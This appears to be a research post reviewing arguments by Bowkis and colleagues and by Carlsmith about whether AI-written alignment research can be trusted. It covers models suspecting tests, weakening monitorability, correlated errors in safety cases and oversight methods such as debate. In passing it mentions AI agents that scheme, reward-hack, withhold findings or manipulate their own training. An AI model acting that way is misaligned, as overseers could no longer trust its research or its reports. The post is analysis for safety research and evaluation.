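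A model that nearly always suspects a test makes such effects harder to study. The simplest method is to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 would be left to compare with the rest, and those would probably be unusual. Watching agents in real use avoids some of these problems, but that is becoming harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

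Developers respond by combining several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff from the research organisation Transluce will also spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing how well its internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These are sensible steps, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

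### How well people judge research

Bowkis and colleagues draw mainly on the history of science to show that people judge research badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct their mistake because they could test their hypotheses. Psychology, where tests are less conclusive, has corrected its mistakes less reliably.

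There is less evidence about alignment research itself. In the TASTE study, safety researchers who had not yet discussed a pair of proposed experiments agreed on the better one only slightly more often than chance. This shows that individual judgements are noisy, but averaging over many reviewers reduces noise. Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on mistakes that most reviewers share, which averaging does not remove. A young field probably has some of these, but nobody has measured how common they are.

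Carlsmith is more optimistic because much alignment research resembles ordinary science. Some of it tries to raise a number, such as the performance gap recovered. A larger part involves experiments whose results need interpretation, but researchers can test competing interpretations with further experiments, and people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Carlsmith worries mainly about what he calls conceptual research, which includes identifying threats and planning overall strategy. Researchers can't settle disputes there with an experiment or formal proof, so they can only think and argue, and people have a much weaker record of judging such arguments in philosophy and political debate.

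Carlsmith also sets a modest target, an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. People already judge work at that level when they read their colleagues' papers, although they usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer and may not have such a reason with an AI system. Expert-level agents could run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself, testing which forms of oversight help judges, studying what happens inside models, and finding out how training on one task affects behaviour on another. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI systems on conceptual questions that nobody can check directly.

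A commenter objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter's example was two experiments on how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. They gave answers of about 1 and 10 milliseconds, and repeating them would give the same two numbers. The commenter explained the discrepancy by saying that one experiment had measured something else. Carlsmith replied that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but researchers can test the idea once somebody suggests it. The relevant question is how one can evaluate a claim, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it.

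The commenter still objected that people can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper makes a mistaken assumption, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that this is no worse for alignment than for other research, as long as the reviewer isn't deliberately withholding what it notices. This is a fair answer to the claim that alignment is uniquely hard to automate, but it doesn't make a favourable safety assessment any easier to trust, because such an assessment is partly a claim that nothing important is missing.

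Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first expert-level agents without much AI help. That seems plausible while people can still read most of the evidence, but less so once agents produce it faster than anyone can read.

### Why AI errors could be harder to find

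Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a hundred human-written papers contain ten serious errors, eight obvious and two subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, 2.6 errors survive review. If a hundred AI-written papers contain only four errors, all subtle, an average of 3.6 survive. This invented example shows why Bowkis and colleagues can expect reviewed AI research to contain more errors than reviewed human research even if the agents make fewer mistakes.

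Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer might spot that name, but models can also pick up on subtler clues that a reviewer would not think to check. Some of the agents' arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow. If agents also begin to design the measures of success, their mistakes could spread further, because every later study that optimises a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

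This is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors current models make are fairly easy to catch. That is weak reassurance, because a count of known errors leaves out those that went unnoticed.

One commenter thinks the paper focuses on the wrong outcome. The commenter expects people to know that AI-generated research contains mistakes, even if they can't tell where, and to give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change researchers' minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort, and decision-makers' beliefs change little. Whether discounting the research protects them from overconfidence depends on whether the mistakes are independent.

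### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies then come out in the model's favour. Each result was twice as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds of misalignment:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{4096}.$$

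The risk falls from 20% to about 0.02%.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption, for instance that a certain theory of how models behave is correct. There is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case a misaligned model would produce the same ten results as readily as an aligned one. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(0.9 \times \frac{1}{2^{10}} + 0.1\right) \approx \frac{1}{40}.$$

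The risk is now about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, even though no individual study contains an error. Together, the ten studies provide little more evidence than three independent ones would. Further studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the 0.1 term stays the same as studies are added.

Giving each study less weight doesn't solve this. A cautious reader who treats each result as favouring alignment by only 1.5 to 1, but still treats the studies as independent, arrives at a risk of about 0.4%, which is far too low. That reader also becomes more confident with every additional paper. The commenter's discount works only if readers apply it to the whole body of research.

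Varying the assumptions or testing them helps much more. If five of the studies rely on one assumption and five on another, each with a separate 10% chance of being false, the risk falls to about 0.4%. If all ten rely on one assumption, but researchers first reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk is about 0.3%.

In practice, the developer doesn't start with a list of shared assumptions. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did, and so are human reviewers who learned the field from the same papers. Bowkis and colleagues add that the links can change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

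Safety engineers already draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the technique. However, a network can include only the links someone has thought of. One commenter recalls the models banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how defaults were related, so they could not tell from those data what would happen when prices fell.

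A developer could also ask an agent to pick a few decisive papers, which would leave fewer links to consider. The assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

### Learning from tasks that people can check

Since people can't reliably grade the tasks that matter most, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent might learn to predict them by understanding what makes models honest. Or it might learn only how the tests work, in which case its training would be only as good as the tests are at measuring honesty.

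Some people expect that enough reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will produce good judgement in general, and models already write well even though writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are fairly good at judging writing, so developers could train models on it directly. The advice experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is better evidence that training can carry over to a very different situation. But the researchers could measure behaviour in that situation, and developers would need to rely on generalisation where they can't measure behaviour.

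Carlsmith suggests studying how skill carries over between levels of difficulty. If people can grade physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Success would be some evidence that the skill also carries over to level three. A commenter pointed out that the model might instead have learned to produce answers that look right to people. At the first two levels those answers are mostly right, so the test would not distinguish this model from one that had learned to solve the problems.

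A better test needs cases where the answer that looks right is different from the one that is right. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research finished after a model's training data ends, so that researchers can check the model's answers against results it wasn't trained on. Older models would provide more cases. Results that contradicted what most experts expected would be especially useful, because an agent that had only learned to agree with experts would get them wrong. If training on checkable tasks repeatedly improved performance on such cases, that would be good evidence that it also helps with research of a similar kind and difficulty.

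The other possibility is a theory of generalisation good enough to make testing on the final task unnecessary. To justify relying on it that much, the theory would have to predict, before anyone ran the experiments, which training tasks generalise.

### Testing better oversight

Developers could instead improve the grading itself. Debate and recursive reward modelling both try to replace a judgement that people make badly with smaller ones that they make well. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the smaller judgements will always be easy. For example, people might have to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether a new agent is scheming. That question is narrower than whether the agent is safe, but experts could still disagree about it. Breaking up the problem helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is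 true in alignment research.

Someone then has to combine the parts into an overall assessment. Debate was designed for claims that follow from their parts by deduction, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example above, a judge could assess all ten studies correctly and still underestimate the risk a hundredfold. Bowkis and colleagues know of no oversight method that handles this problem satisfactorily.

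One proposal is to test new methods on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. If a method works, non-experts who use it should come much closer to the experts' answers, including on questions where the pieces of evidence are linked in complicated ways. A separate test could check whether agents correctly estimate the probabilities of related events. Good results would justify using the method on problems where the gap between judge and model is about as wide as the gap between the non-experts and the experts. They would be weaker evidence about a model that understands things no expert does.

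In another proposed test, one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, also with AI help, looks for them. The share of errors found would be a useful measure of a review process, but it would not include honest mistakes that neither team recognised, which the argument is mainly about.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would be the score for the new studies. This gives an automatic check for part of a fuzzy task, but it rewards agreement with the original papers, so new studies that repeated a mistake the papers shared would score well. People would have to find the mistake, though they would have far fewer pages to search.
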